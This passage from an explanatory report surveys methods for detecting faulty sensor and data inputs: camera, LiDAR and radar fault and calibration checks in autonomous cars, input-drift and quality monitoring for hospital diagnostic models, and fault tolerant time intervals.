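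One fault-detection system groups neighbouring radar echoes into objects and runs separate detectors on the camera and LiDAR data. It then marks the centre of each object on the camera image and measures how far the camera's and LiDAR's centres are from the radar's. A deviation of at least 30% for the camera or 15% for the LiDAR counts as a fault. The limits are wide partly because the system compares the radar with the latest available results instead of waiting for all the detectors to finish, and those results may show where an object was a moment earlier.

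A second program identifies the type of fault using entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0 bits, while one whose pixels are spread evenly over 256 grey levels has 8. The program's version of entropy also accounts for each pixel's neighbours, because random noise makes a pixel differ from those around it. A small neural network uses changes in the entropy of the camera and LiDAR data over time to pick one of the fault types.

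The team then repeated the experiment with a car on a university campus:

| | nuScenes recordings | Test car |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of fault detection | 96.93% | 95.33% |
| Average time to detect a fault | 0.81 s | 0.87 s |
| Accuracy in naming the fault type | 90.12% | 82.89% |
| Average time to name it | 1.28 s | 1.36 s |

There were no false alarms in the fault-free runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the results on recordings come from only 26 runs, some of which contained faults. Even if all 26 had been fault-free, a detector that raises a false alarm in one run out of ten would have had about a 6% chance of raising none.

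A single short LiDAR freeze could be over before the alarm. On the recordings, misalignment in space or time took an average of 1.28 seconds to detect, while the longest freeze the team injected covered 10 frames, or half a second at the sensor's 20 frames per second.

The method's main weakness is its use of radar as the reference. Jin and colleagues assumed that the radar was completely accurate and ignored gaps in its data. Real radars have gaps, and two radars in the NHTSA tests detected a parked car late even when nothing obstructed them. If a minor collision rotated the radar, a working camera and LiDAR would both appear to deviate from it.

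With three sensors, software can compare every pair instead of choosing one sensor in advance as the reference. If the camera and LiDAR agree with each other but not with the radar, the radar is probably at fault. This works as long as the sensors fail independently. Possenti and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera but not the radar. They don't consider it reasonable for delayed data, calibration errors or combined faults, because a sensor can then seem to work correctly when examined alone, and two sensors can be wrong together.

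### Checking calibration on the road

On the road, software has to check the calibration of a car's sensors using whatever is in view, whereas a workshop can use printed targets at known positions. The software typically projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image and checks whether the two line up, for example whether sudden changes in distance coincide with visible edges.

In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compare camera images with projected LiDAR points. One half of the network turns the image into a grid of features, and the other half does the same for the points. D is the distance between the two sets of features at each grid position. Training minimises D² when the calibration is right and max(0, 4 − D)² when it is wrong, which draws matching features together and pushes mismatched ones at least 4 units apart. A second network then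 uses the features to classify the sensors as calibrated or miscalibrated.

On 4,541 frames from KITTI, the network found 98.8% of errors that combined a shift of 4 to 10 centimetres with a rotation of 0.5 to 5 degrees. For rotations of only 0.5 to 1 degree, it found 98.0%. It raised no false alarms, and a check took 26.5 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

The test left out the hardest cases, because the calibrated frames had errors of at most 0.1 degrees and the miscalibrated ones at least 0.5. It therefore doesn't show how the network would classify an error of 0.3 degrees, which shifts an object 50 metres away by 26 centimetres. The network also did worse with errors in the camera's own calibration, such as a wrong focal length, and missed 7% to 12% of them. Tahiraj and colleagues warn that software trying to correct the alignment automatically can mistake such an error for a moved sensor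 and adjust the position of a LiDAR that hasn't moved.

#### Which sensor moved?

Comparing camera and LiDAR data can show that the two sensors are misaligned, but not which one has moved. Turning the LiDAR 3 degrees one way produces the same mismatch as turning the camera 3 degrees the other way. *FlowCalib* points out that correction software is usually trained on examples in which only the LiDAR has moved. If the camera moves instead, the software shifts the correct LiDAR data to match the misaligned camera.

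*FlowCalib* checks the LiDAR alone, using the apparent motion of stationary objects. When a car drives straight ahead, a lamp post should move straight backwards in the point cloud. If the LiDAR is turned by an angle θ, the post also seems to slide sideways by the distance driven times sin θ. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres in half a second, so a half-degree error makes the post seem to slide 8.7 centimetres sideways. One post is weak evidence of a misaligned LiDAR, but the same bias in thousands of points is hard to explain in any other way.

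The method has to exclude moving objects, because a car changing lanes also slides sideways. In the experiments, the team identified moving objects using the dataset's labels. A car on the road has no such labels, so it would have to recognise moving objects itself, using a LiDAR that may be misaligned.

A third sensor can also help locate the error. *RLCNet* (2025) describes a network that estimates the alignment of every pair among LiDAR, radar and camera. If the three estimates are consistent, converting a position from LiDAR to camera, then to radar and back to LiDAR should return the original position. If only the radar has moved, its alignment with both other sensors changes, but the alignment between camera and LiDAR does not. The network's average errors are below 0.25 degrees and 1.5 centimetres. The bent-bracket fault is only twice that angle, so a single estimate might not clearly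 distinguish the fault from the network's own error. The system averages its estimates over time to reduce the random part of that error.

#### Timing, and when to trust a correction

Software can tell a timing error from a rotated sensor because only the timing error's offset grows with speed. Suppose the positions of roadside signs measured by the LiDAR and a side camera differ by 0.5 metres at 10 metres per second and by 1 metre at 20 metres per second. The offset divided by the speed is 50 milliseconds in both cases, which points to a delay of that length. Timestamps and sequence counters also help detect timing errors, but not when a sensor's clock is wrong and its messages still arrive in order.

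Recent papers address the risk of false corrections. *CalibSwitch* (2026) notes that how reliable a correction is depends on what the sensors have observed. For example, an empty, straight motorway offers few edges to align and few turns that could reveal a delay. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) proposes a confidence test that a correction must pass before the system uses it. Its evaluation used artificial drift and did not cover the effect on driving.

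### Diagnostic graphs

A car makes many such comparisons, and a failed one shows only that something it covers is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines the results in a diagnostic graph. The graph links each comparison to the possible faults, in the perception software's modules or their outputs, that could make it fail. The pattern of passed and failed comparisons then helps to identify the faulty module.

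Their simplest example has three modules: a LiDAR detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that combines the objects from both. One test compares the LiDAR's objects with the camera's. Another compares the camera's objects with the fused ones. If the tests are reliable and only one module is faulty, each pattern has one explanation:

| LiDAR and camera | Camera and fused objects | Faulty module |
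|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | None |
| Disagree | Agree | LiDAR detector |
| Agree | Disagree | Fusion |
| Disagree | Disagree | Camera detector |

For larger systems, the software searches for the smallest set of faults that could have produced the pattern of test results. Each failed test must involve at least one fault in that set.

The smallest explanation can be wrong. If the LiDAR has shifted and the fusion module relies on it, as Apollo's does, the LiDAR's objects and the fused objects are wrong in the same way, and the working camera's objects match neither. This is the pattern in the last row of the table, so the search identifies the camera as faulty. Also comparing the LiDAR's objects with the fused objects wouldn't help because they agree, but adding an independent radar might.

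#### How many faults can the tests identify?

There is a mathematical limit on how many simultaneous faults such a system is guaranteed to identify. Suppose each test compares two items and may pass by accident when both are faulty. With N possible faults, the guarantee can cover at most

κ ≤ (N − 1)/2

As in a majority vote, if half or more of the items are faulty and agree with one another, the test results can look the same as if the others were at fault. The number of faults the system is guaranteed to identify, κ, is therefore at most one with three items and three with seven. κ also cannot exceed the number of tests that involve any given item, so an output checked by only one test limits the guarantee for the whole system to one fault. Adding sensors helps only if enough tests connect them.

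The guarantee also depends on how reliable the tests are. Antonante and colleagues built a graph for Apollo's obstacle detection with four modules (LiDAR, camera, radar and fusion) and 18 tests. The tests compared six pairs of outputs, checking each pair for missing or extra objects, positions more than 2.5 metres apart and conflicting labels such as "car" and "pedestrian". If every test were perfect, the system could always identify up to five simultaneous faults. If a test may pass when everything it checks is faulty, the number drops to three. Tests that may pass whenever any fault is present are the easiest to build, but they provide no guarantee.

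#### Results on Apollo

The team therefore also tried methods that treat test results as uncertain evidence. One of these, a factor graph, learns from examples how often each test misses a fault or gives a false alarm, then calculates the most likely combination of faults. The examples came from simulated scenes designed to be difficult, including one with an overturned truck and one in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle.

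The factor graph was 93.3% accurate at judging whether each possible fault was present, with 96.7% accuracy for outputs and 83.0% for modules. A much simpler rule, which always attributes the fault to the sensor that the designer considers less reliable, was 92.4% accurate overall and slightly better on modules, at 85.6%. Accuracy is high partly because most faults are absent most of the time. The factor graph found only 67% of the faults that were present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real.

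The factor graph was less accurate than the basic rules at the simpler task of detecting whether anything was wrong (76.7% compared with 89.1%). The basic rules raise an alarm as soon as one test fails, while the factor graph may treat a single failure as a false alarm. A car could use the basic rules to detect a fault and the factor graph to locate it.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then stopped for a while because the deer had left the radar's view and both the camera and the LiDAR missed it. Ten repeats in different light and weather produced no false alarms.

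These experiments tested failures to recognise a scene, which the team also counts as faults. They did not include broken or misaligned sensors, and some of the tests would be too coarse to detect those. A half-degree LiDAR rotation shifts an object by 2.5 metres only at about 286 metres, so the position test would not detect it at normal range. The test for missing objects compares only the number of objects, so it would still pass if one detector missed a cyclist but reported a nonexistent object elsewhere.

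### Learned detectors

Tahiraj's calibration check and Jin's fault classifier both learn from labelled examples of faults. Antonante and colleagues also tried graph neural networks, which learn directly from the pattern of test results. The best network was 92.8% accurate, slightly below the factor graph, so learning more of the task from data did not help in that study.

Learned detectors can pick up complicated patterns that no engineer would write down as a rule, but they struggle with faults that differ from their training examples. A classifier trained on 12 fault types can only output one of those 12, even if the real fault is something else, such as moisture spreading behind a cracked lens. Another approach is to train a network only on data from working sensors. One such network compresses and reconstructs each input, and a large difference between the input and the reconstruction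 suggests a fault. This method doesn't need a list of faults, but it doesn't identify the cause, and it may mistake an unusual truck for a sensor fault.

A detector that assesses image quality independently of the perception model, such as the monitor by Becker and colleagues described earlier, can pick up mild corruption that hardly shows in the model's confidence. It would still miss a camera that points the wrong way but produces sharp images.

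### Predicting what each fault would look like

The same symptom can have different causes. A camera may recognise few details because its lens is broken or because the scene is dark. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, separate such causes by calculating what a set of tests would show under each one, given the current scene and motion. The system compares these predictions with the actual results and updates the probability of each fault:

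new probability ∝ old probability × chance of the observed results if that fault is present

Suppose a broken lens and a dark scene are equally likely at first. The camera then turns slightly, and many pixels stay the same although the view should have moved. If this happens 80% of the time with a broken lens and 10% of the time in a dark scene, the probability of a broken lens rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

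In this example, the evidence came from the turn. An active version of the method searches for movements that would make the predictions for different faults as distinct as possible, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path. Unlike most of the comparisons above, it does not need a second sensor.

Han and colleagues tested it in a simulation of a spacecraft with one camera near an asteroid. The three simulated faults were unwanted rotation, a broken lens and a view with too little visible detail. With severe faults, every method identified the cause within 0.4 seconds, including one with simple fixed thresholds. With mild faults, only the active version succeeded in all three cases.

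The result is promising for detecting subtle errors because it concerns the mild cases, but it may not transfer to a car. A spacecraft can turn its camera safely, while a car in traffic may have to wait for a bend in the road. The method also assumes only one fault at a time, so it can't handle a cracked lens that also has condensation. It also needs predictions of how each fault affects the tests in each situation, and streets vary far more than the surface of one asteroid.

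### Do tests on injected faults predict performance on real ones?

The published figures are hard to compare directly, because each study tested different faults and measured success in its own way.

| Study | Faults | Detection | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, test car | 12 injected camera and LiDAR faults | 95.3% accuracy | None in fault-free runs | 0.87 s |
| Tahiraj and colleagues | Injected misalignment | 98.8% found | None | 26.5 ms per check |
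| Antonante and colleagues, basic rules | Recognition errors in simulation | 89.1% accuracy | None in the deer scenario, which used the factor graph | Tests every 0.3 s |
| Han and colleagues, active version | 3 simulated camera faults | All severe and mild cases | Not reported | Within 0.4 s for severe faults |

None of these studies measured how often a detector finds faults that developed naturally in a car's sensors. Jin and colleagues injected the same artificial faults into a real car's data as they drove it. Their road test included real delays, a busy computer and a different sensor arrangement, but no real sensor damage. Those changes alone cut the detector's accuracy in naming the fault from 90% to 83%. Real faults could reduce it further, since their symptoms would also differ from the training examples.

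Injected faults often start suddenly at a fixed strength, which tends to make them easier to detect than real ones. A residual test detects sudden errors well and slow ones badly, so a benchmark full of sudden faults would overstate its performance. Possenti and colleagues describe gradual calibration drift as especially insidious because the system keeps working while its sensor readings slowly diverge. Their toolkit can make some faults, such as laser ageing, grow from mild to extreme over a recording. It labels every faulty frame, so researchers can measure how far a fault had progressed before a detector flagged it. But the team set many of the severity levels by judgement, so they advise treating results as evidence of sensitivity and checking detectors on real degraded data.

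The closest thing to such a check is the NHTSA study's test of production cars with obstructed radars, described earlier. One car took about 15 minutes to report a fault and another never did, so the research methods' delays of about a second may not hold on the road.

Tests with injected faults are more useful for ruling out detectors than for showing that they work on the road. If a detector misses an isolated one-degree sensor rotation in a recording, it will probably miss the same rotation in a car that is also vibrating and driving through rain. Passing the test doesn't show that it would catch the rotation in those conditions. Most experiments also keep the fault present long enough for the detector to respond, so detection of intermittent faults is largely untested, even with injected faults.

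## How do hospitals detect faulty inputs to diagnostic models?

Hospitals can check inputs to diagnostic models using test objects with known properties, the patient's earlier results, and thousands of inputs from other patients. They need these references because they rarely have a second scan of the same patient from the same moment, whereas a car can compare its camera with its LiDAR. Some checks examine a single input before the model processes it. Others track inputs over time to detect changes too small to notice in any one image or result.

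### Test objects and calibration

Hospitals check scanners by scanning a test object, called a phantom, instead of a patient. For CT, a radiographer scans a cylinder of water, which should measure 0 Hounsfield units. If the scanner's stored value for water is 1% too high, as in the adrenal example earlier, the cylinder measures about −10. A typical tolerance is about 5 units either way, so the scanner fails the test, even though a patient's scan with the same error looks normal. For an X-ray panel, staff take an image of a uniform plate to find dead pixels and uneven shading.

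Whether a test catches a fault depends on its pass limit. The X-ray unit at MD Anderson passed every week with the wrong calibration file because the manufacturer set the minimum score too low to catch the error. The unit's score nearly doubled after the repair, so comparing it with a correctly calibrated unit of the same model would have been a stricter test.

Scanning a phantom reveals lasting faults in the scanner, but a morning test misses a connector that fails at noon and can't predict that a patient will move. It also misses errors later in the pipeline unless staff send the phantom image through to the model's input and check the pixels there.

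### Image metadata and image quality

The simplest image checks use only the metadata. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes software at the Mayo Clinic that uses DICOM metadata to decide which of 17 in-house radiology algorithms should receive an image. One algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed on images from new CT scanners. The team traced the crashes to large images and thin slices, then added a rule that excludes images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres. On the large images, the algorithm had often run for more than an hour before failing, longer than the 44 minutes specialists typically needed without its help. The team's monitoring also raises an alert when an unknown scanner model appears or a setting falls outside its previous range.

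Metadata can't show that an image is blurred. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* reports a strong correlation between two image-quality scores and the accuracy of its wrist fracture model. But both scores compare the degraded image with a clean original, which a hospital doesn't have for a new patient. A practical check has to work without an original, for example by measuring how much the image differs from ordinary images.

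Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, tested such a check at the US Food and Drug Administration. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and the software measures how similar the list is to the average for normal images. It flags any image whose similarity is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Simple statistics such as average brightness were not enough to tell chest X-rays from other images. The check caught 98.0% of CT images in the wrong orientation, 98.4% of X-rays that did not show a chest, and 85.4% of children's chest X-rays in a stream meant for adults. These inputs differ greatly from normal images, so the results give little evidence of how well the check would detect slight blur or a small calibration error.

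Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, applied a related check to 898 chest X-rays at a British hospital trust. They condensed each image to 27 numbers, x, and calculated

T² = (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m)

where m is the average image and S describes the normal variation. This is the same kind of distance as d² in the vehicle's residual test. The check flagged 78 images, and the team attributes 90% of them to real quality problems, most often poor positioning. However, that category includes implants and medical devices, which are not errors. The team also set the threshold to flag close to a tenth of the images and chose the sample partly to include images with artefacts, so the 78 flags don't show how common bad images are. Nor does the study report how many poor images passed.

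### Signal quality in ECGs and pulse sensors

Software can easily detect a flat ECG trace or one stuck at its maximum. A method for detecting subtler faults runs two heartbeat detectors, one more sensitive to noise than the other, and divides the number of beats they agree on by the total number of distinct beats they find. The score is close to 1 on a clean signal. If the detectors find 10 and 14 beats and agree on 9, the score is 9/(10 + 14 − 9) = 0.6.

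Another method measures how closely each pulse wave correlates with the patient's average wave. Movement distorts the wave and lowers the correlation, but a rhythm disorder can do the same. A strict cutoff may therefore reject recordings from the patients a rhythm model is meant to find.

A weak pulsing signal from a pulse oximeter suggests poor contact. Checking for a weak signal would miss the loose clip described earlier, because the clip's movement strengthened the signal. Comparing the oximeter's pulse rate with an ECG's heart rate could catch it. If the hand shakes twice a second, the oximeter may count 120 pulses a minute while the ECG counts 80 beats.

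### Swapped electrodes

Software can detect swapped arm electrodes by comparing a limb lead with a chest lead, but not by adding up the limb leads. Lead I and V6, the chest lead furthest to the patient's left, record the heart from roughly the same side, so their main waves usually point the same way. The swap inverts lead I but not V6, so the software can flag a strongly negative correlation between them.

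Swapping the right arm and right leg electrodes makes lead II almost flat, because it then compares the two legs, which have nearly the same voltage. Swapping the left arm and left leg electrodes doesn't produce a flat lead. The best check is often to compare the trace with the patient's previous ECG, although a new heart problem can also change the trace.

### Laboratory results and diagnosis codes

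A delta check compares a laboratory result with the patient's previous one. If a patient's glucose goes from 5.5 to 99, the increase is 18-fold, which matches the conversion factor from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, so a unit error is more likely than a real change. A delta check could also have caught the hypothetical urine protein error described earlier, because the false value was a hundred times the patient's usual level. The check needs an earlier result, which a new patient may not have.

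Hospitals can check the results of related tests against each other. The haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, is normally about three times the haemoglobin in grams per decilitre. A haematocrit of 42 with a haemoglobin of 8 suggests that one of the two is wrong.

Diagnosis codes have no physical limits, so MGH CLAI proposes a quality score Q for each patient's codes. It averages six measures, such as how specific the codes are and whether the patient's drugs match the diagnoses. The group then adjusts the model's risk estimate:

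adjusted risk = raw risk × [1 + α(Q − Q_ref)/Q_ref]

With α = 2.5 and an average data quality Q_ref of 0.6, a patient with a data quality of 0.5 and a raw risk of 40% gets an adjusted risk of 23%. This correction is questionable for patients with faulty records because it lowers their estimated risk, when poor data are a reason to be less certain of the estimate.

### Comparing recent inputs with a reference

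To monitor a stream of inputs, a hospital stores a reference sample from a period when the system worked and compares recent inputs with it. For a single quantity, such as average image brightness, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the brightness level at which the share of darker images differs most between the two samples. Suppose 30% of the reference images and 45% of the recent ones are darker than that level, a gap of 15 percentage points. With 200 images in each sample, a gap of more than about 13.6 points is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test raises an alarm. With 100 in each, the threshold is about 19 points, so the same gap raises no alarm.

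*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* used this test with a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. The test detected a sudden switch to another manufacturer's X-ray equipment, and the model's AUC was lower on the new images.

Images need many features, and a fault may change how the features vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles this by measuring the similarity k between pairs of images:

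MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the recent sample − 2 × average k between the two

If both samples come from the same source, pairs across the samples are as similar as pairs within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is unusually high, the software mixes the two samples, splits them at random and recalculates the value, repeating the process, for example, 999 times. If only ten random splits give a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 11/1000, or 0.011, because the real split is also counted.

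### The cumulative sum test

A comparison of two samples has to wait until the recent sample is large enough. A cumulative sum test updates after every reading, which may be a property of one image or a daily average. The software first standardises the reading by subtracting the normal mean and dividing by the normal standard deviation. It then adds the result z to a running sum, minus an allowance of 0.25:

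S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.25)

The alarm sounds when the sum, S, passes 5. While the equipment works, z averages zero, so subtracting the allowance keeps bringing the sum back towards its floor. If a fault permanently raises the readings by 0.5 standard deviations, the sum grows by an average of 0.25 per reading and reaches 5 after about 20 readings. A second sum detects downward shifts.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, works through 20 simulated readings whose mean rises by about 0.45 standard deviations from the eleventh onwards:

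| Reading | Standardised value | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 |

None of the 20 readings exceeds three standard deviations, so a check on individual readings would not detect the shift. The sum passes 5 at the third reading after the shift, which is sooner than average because these readings happened to be high.

The lecture also gives an approximation for the average number of readings until an alarm. With allowance k, threshold h and b = 2k(h + 1.166), it is

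(e^b − b − 1)/(2k²)

For k = 0.25 and h = 5, a healthy stream causes a false alarm about every 142 readings, or every 71 if a second sum watches for downward shifts. Replacing k with 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 gives the delay after a shift of 0.5, which is 17 readings, close to the simple estimate of 20. Raising the threshold to about 8.6 extends the time between upward false alarms to 1,000 readings and the delay to 31.

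These figures assume independent readings. In one of the lecture's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cut the time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. Successive readings in hospital data are often correlated, for example when the same patient has an X-ray every morning.

Hospitals used CUSUM charts before they had AI models to monitor. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) applied them to routine records of newborns in poor condition. Luis and colleagues applied them to the results of two commercial chest X-ray products, adjusting for each patient's age and sex. They set the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a finding. If a patient has a 10% chance of a positive result, a chart for a doubling adds ln(2/1.1) = 0.60 to its running sum when the result is positive and subtracts ln(1.1) =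 0.10 when it is negative. Most charts stayed within their limits, and four raised alarms. Some of the four may be due to chance, because the team ran many charts and each had about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

### Why the test misses rare faults

A fault in one scan in a thousand has little lasting effect on a cumulative sum. If each faulty scan reads 4 standard deviations too high, the average rises by only 0.004, far below the allowance of 0.25. A single bad scan lifts the sum by about 3.75, and the next 15 or so ordinary readings bring it back towards zero. The bad scan triggers an alarm only if the sum was already above 1.25.

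The fault is even harder to detect in daily averages. With 400 scans a day, one faulty scan raises that day's average by 4/400 = 0.01. The daily average normally has a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05, so the standardised reading rises by 0.2, which is still less than the allowance.

A three-standard-deviation limit on individual scans would catch most of these faults immediately. It would also flag about 2.7 normal scans per thousand, so roughly three out of four alarms would be false. Both tests would usually miss a fault of one standard deviation that affects one scan in a thousand. Hospitals are more likely to detect intermittent faults if they count flagged scans separately for each machine, since a fault in one detector may double that machine's count without noticeably changing the hospital's total.

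### Two Canadian studies

In the 2024 *Nature Communications* paper *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues showed that inputs can change without a visible change in accuracy. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group near Toronto, and a model that detects 14 findings. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compared samples of 500 images from different months, using both image features and the model's outputs. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, while the model's average AUC stayed almost flat.

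The team also artificially changed the mix of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in those over 65 only once it reached 30%. At the same sample size, it detected a 40% increase in men. With 500 images, it detected no increase in men, even at the maximum of 50%. A large hospital may collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one may need months.

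These were changes in patients, not equipment faults. Before testing, Kore and colleagues removed images with incomplete metadata and images from rarely used machines, which excluded some of the errors a hospital would want to find.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The team monitored the model for data shifts by applying maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions, to its outputs. This method did not require records of which patients had died. The team chose it after testing several monitors on data with added noise or swapped inputs, which resemble real pipeline faults.

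The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ran two blood tests, BNP for heart strain and D-dimer for clots. After these changes, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A change in testing caused this shift, but a broken feed that drops results could look similar. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

The monitor detected no shift when it analyzed the pandemic months as one block, but it detected one in April 2020 when it used a 14-day moving window. A quarterly comparison could similarly miss a fault that lasts two weeks.

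### Why watching accuracy is slow

To measure a model's accuracy directly, a hospital needs to know the true diagnosis. Sepsis may take days to confirm, and a missed cancer may take years to appear. If the patient moves away, the hospital may never learn the diagnosis. Faust and colleagues had no outcome data when the missing troponin results affected their palliative care model.

Waiting for enough cases adds a further delay. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 70 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If one such patient arrives each day and each diagnosis takes three months to confirm, the alarm comes more than five months after the fault. Tracking a cumulative sum of daily input averages could detect the fault in about three weeks if it shifted those averages by half a standard deviation.

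Accuracy also varies without any fault. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model whose AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 over a 19-week period, so a fault that lowered it by 0.02 or 0.03 would have been hard to see. Averages can also hide changes, as in one of Kore and colleagues' experiments, where the overall scores moved by less than 3% while the scores for some individual findings changed more.

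The available diagnoses may be unreliable. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can also affect the software that extracts them from radiology reports. Doctors may also come to agree with the model more often. At one of the two trusts in Luis and colleagues' study, the fitted rate at which four readers accepted the AI's findings rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The study had no independent diagnoses, so it can't distinguish justified trust from overreliance. If the readers relied too much on the AI, checking it against their reports would overstate its accuracy.

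When AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, there is no second opinion to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays.

### Alarms about harmless changes

Input monitoring can be too sensitive. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, contrast changes and lower resolution, and ran them through two models. They used one maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to compare the features inside each model and another to compare the model's outputs. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of trials.

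The team then built feature changes that could not affect the model's outputs. The last layer calculates the outputs as z = Wh + b, where h is a list of 1,024 features. Because there are only 18 outputs, many changes v satisfy Wv = 0, so h + v gives the same outputs as h. The feature test detected all six such changes, and the output test detected none.

This supports the objection that a detected shift is not evidence of harm. Output monitoring predicts some losses better than the feature test does, but not all. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of how much the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, would worsen. It predicted losses in AUC less accurately than guessing the average loss did, and the feature test predicted them best. The two models were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but the feature test also reacted to harmless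 changes with two stronger models.

An input alarm may help a hospital find faults even when the model's accuracy has not dropped. For example, a detector that is losing sensitivity needs attention even if normalisation still keeps the model's answers accurate. The sensible response to an alarm is therefore to inspect the equipment and pipeline, and to have experts label a sample of recent cases to measure the model's performance. Kore and colleagues likewise propose using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels.

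### Who receives the alarm

At the Mayo Clinic, IT staff get automatic emails about crashes and high memory use. Clinicians and imaging specialists report wrong outputs through a ticket system. The AI team reviews usage, failures and input data every week. Hospital leaders and the doctors who proposed an algorithm can see dashboards.

The most useful signal Cook and colleagues describe is a simple one, the number of times an algorithm runs each week. That number fell to zero for an algorithm that maps nerve pathways in the brain. The AI team asked the MRI technologists and learned that they had changed the text description of the scan, so the routing rule no longer matched it. IT staff could see that the images had stopped arriving, but only the technologists knew why. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* similarly says that the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and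 statisticians must work together to investigate an alarm.

Hospitals also need access to the monitoring data to detect faulty inputs. At the second trust in Luis and colleagues' study, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the team had extracted them, so the team could not analyse the trust's inputs or the AI's outputs.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their record systems, according to a survey brief by ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office. Of these hospitals, 82% had evaluated the AI's accuracy and 79% evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, according to Healthcare Dive. Fewer did so for all or most of their models. Three-quarters of hospitals said several groups shared responsibility for evaluation, which can bring in the necessary expertise but may also leave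 nobody clearly responsible for responding to an alarm.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives a lower figure for the same year, reporting that 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models and that most of those lacked continuous drift detection. Different denominators may explain much of the gap, since 79% of the 71% of hospitals that use such AI is 56% of all hospitals. The definitions also differ, as *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital as monitoring only if it monitors most or all of its predictive models.

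None of these figures shows how many hospitals check their models' inputs. A hospital that reviews a model's accuracy once a year can truthfully report that it monitors the model, but a fault like the one at MD Anderson could begin and end between two reviews.

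## How fast must a fault be caught, and what should happen next?

A car has to detect a sensor fault and respond to it before the fault can cause an accident. ISO 26262 calls the time available the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI). It is the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event, according to Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) splits the time that a system uses into two parts. Detection time runs from the occurrence of the fault to its detection, and reaction time runs from there until the system reaches a controlled state. The requirement is

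detection time + reaction time < FTTI

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a BMW system that has 200 milliseconds to switch to a backup after a failure. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car travels 5 metres in that time.

Suppose a camera monitor raises an alarm after 15 bad frames in a row. At 30 frames per second this takes half a second, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 12.5 metres. Whether the alarm comes soon enough depends on how far away the nearest obstacle is. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 25²/(2 × 6) = 52 metres to stop. If a broken-down lorry is 80 metres ahead when the camera fails, the car can travel another 28 metres before it has to brake. This takes 1.1 seconds, so the alarm comes in time, with 0.6 seconds left. If the lorry is 60 metres ahead, the car has to brake within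 0.3 seconds, and the alarm comes too late.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes software that recalculates this limit as the car drives. It simulates following the planned path a little longer and then making the strongest escape manoeuvre allowed. The longest delay that keeps the predicted risk acceptable is the "last safe intervention time". The system keeps several models of its surroundings, and the risk must be acceptable in all of them, so it still accounts for a lorry that is missing from one model if another contains it.

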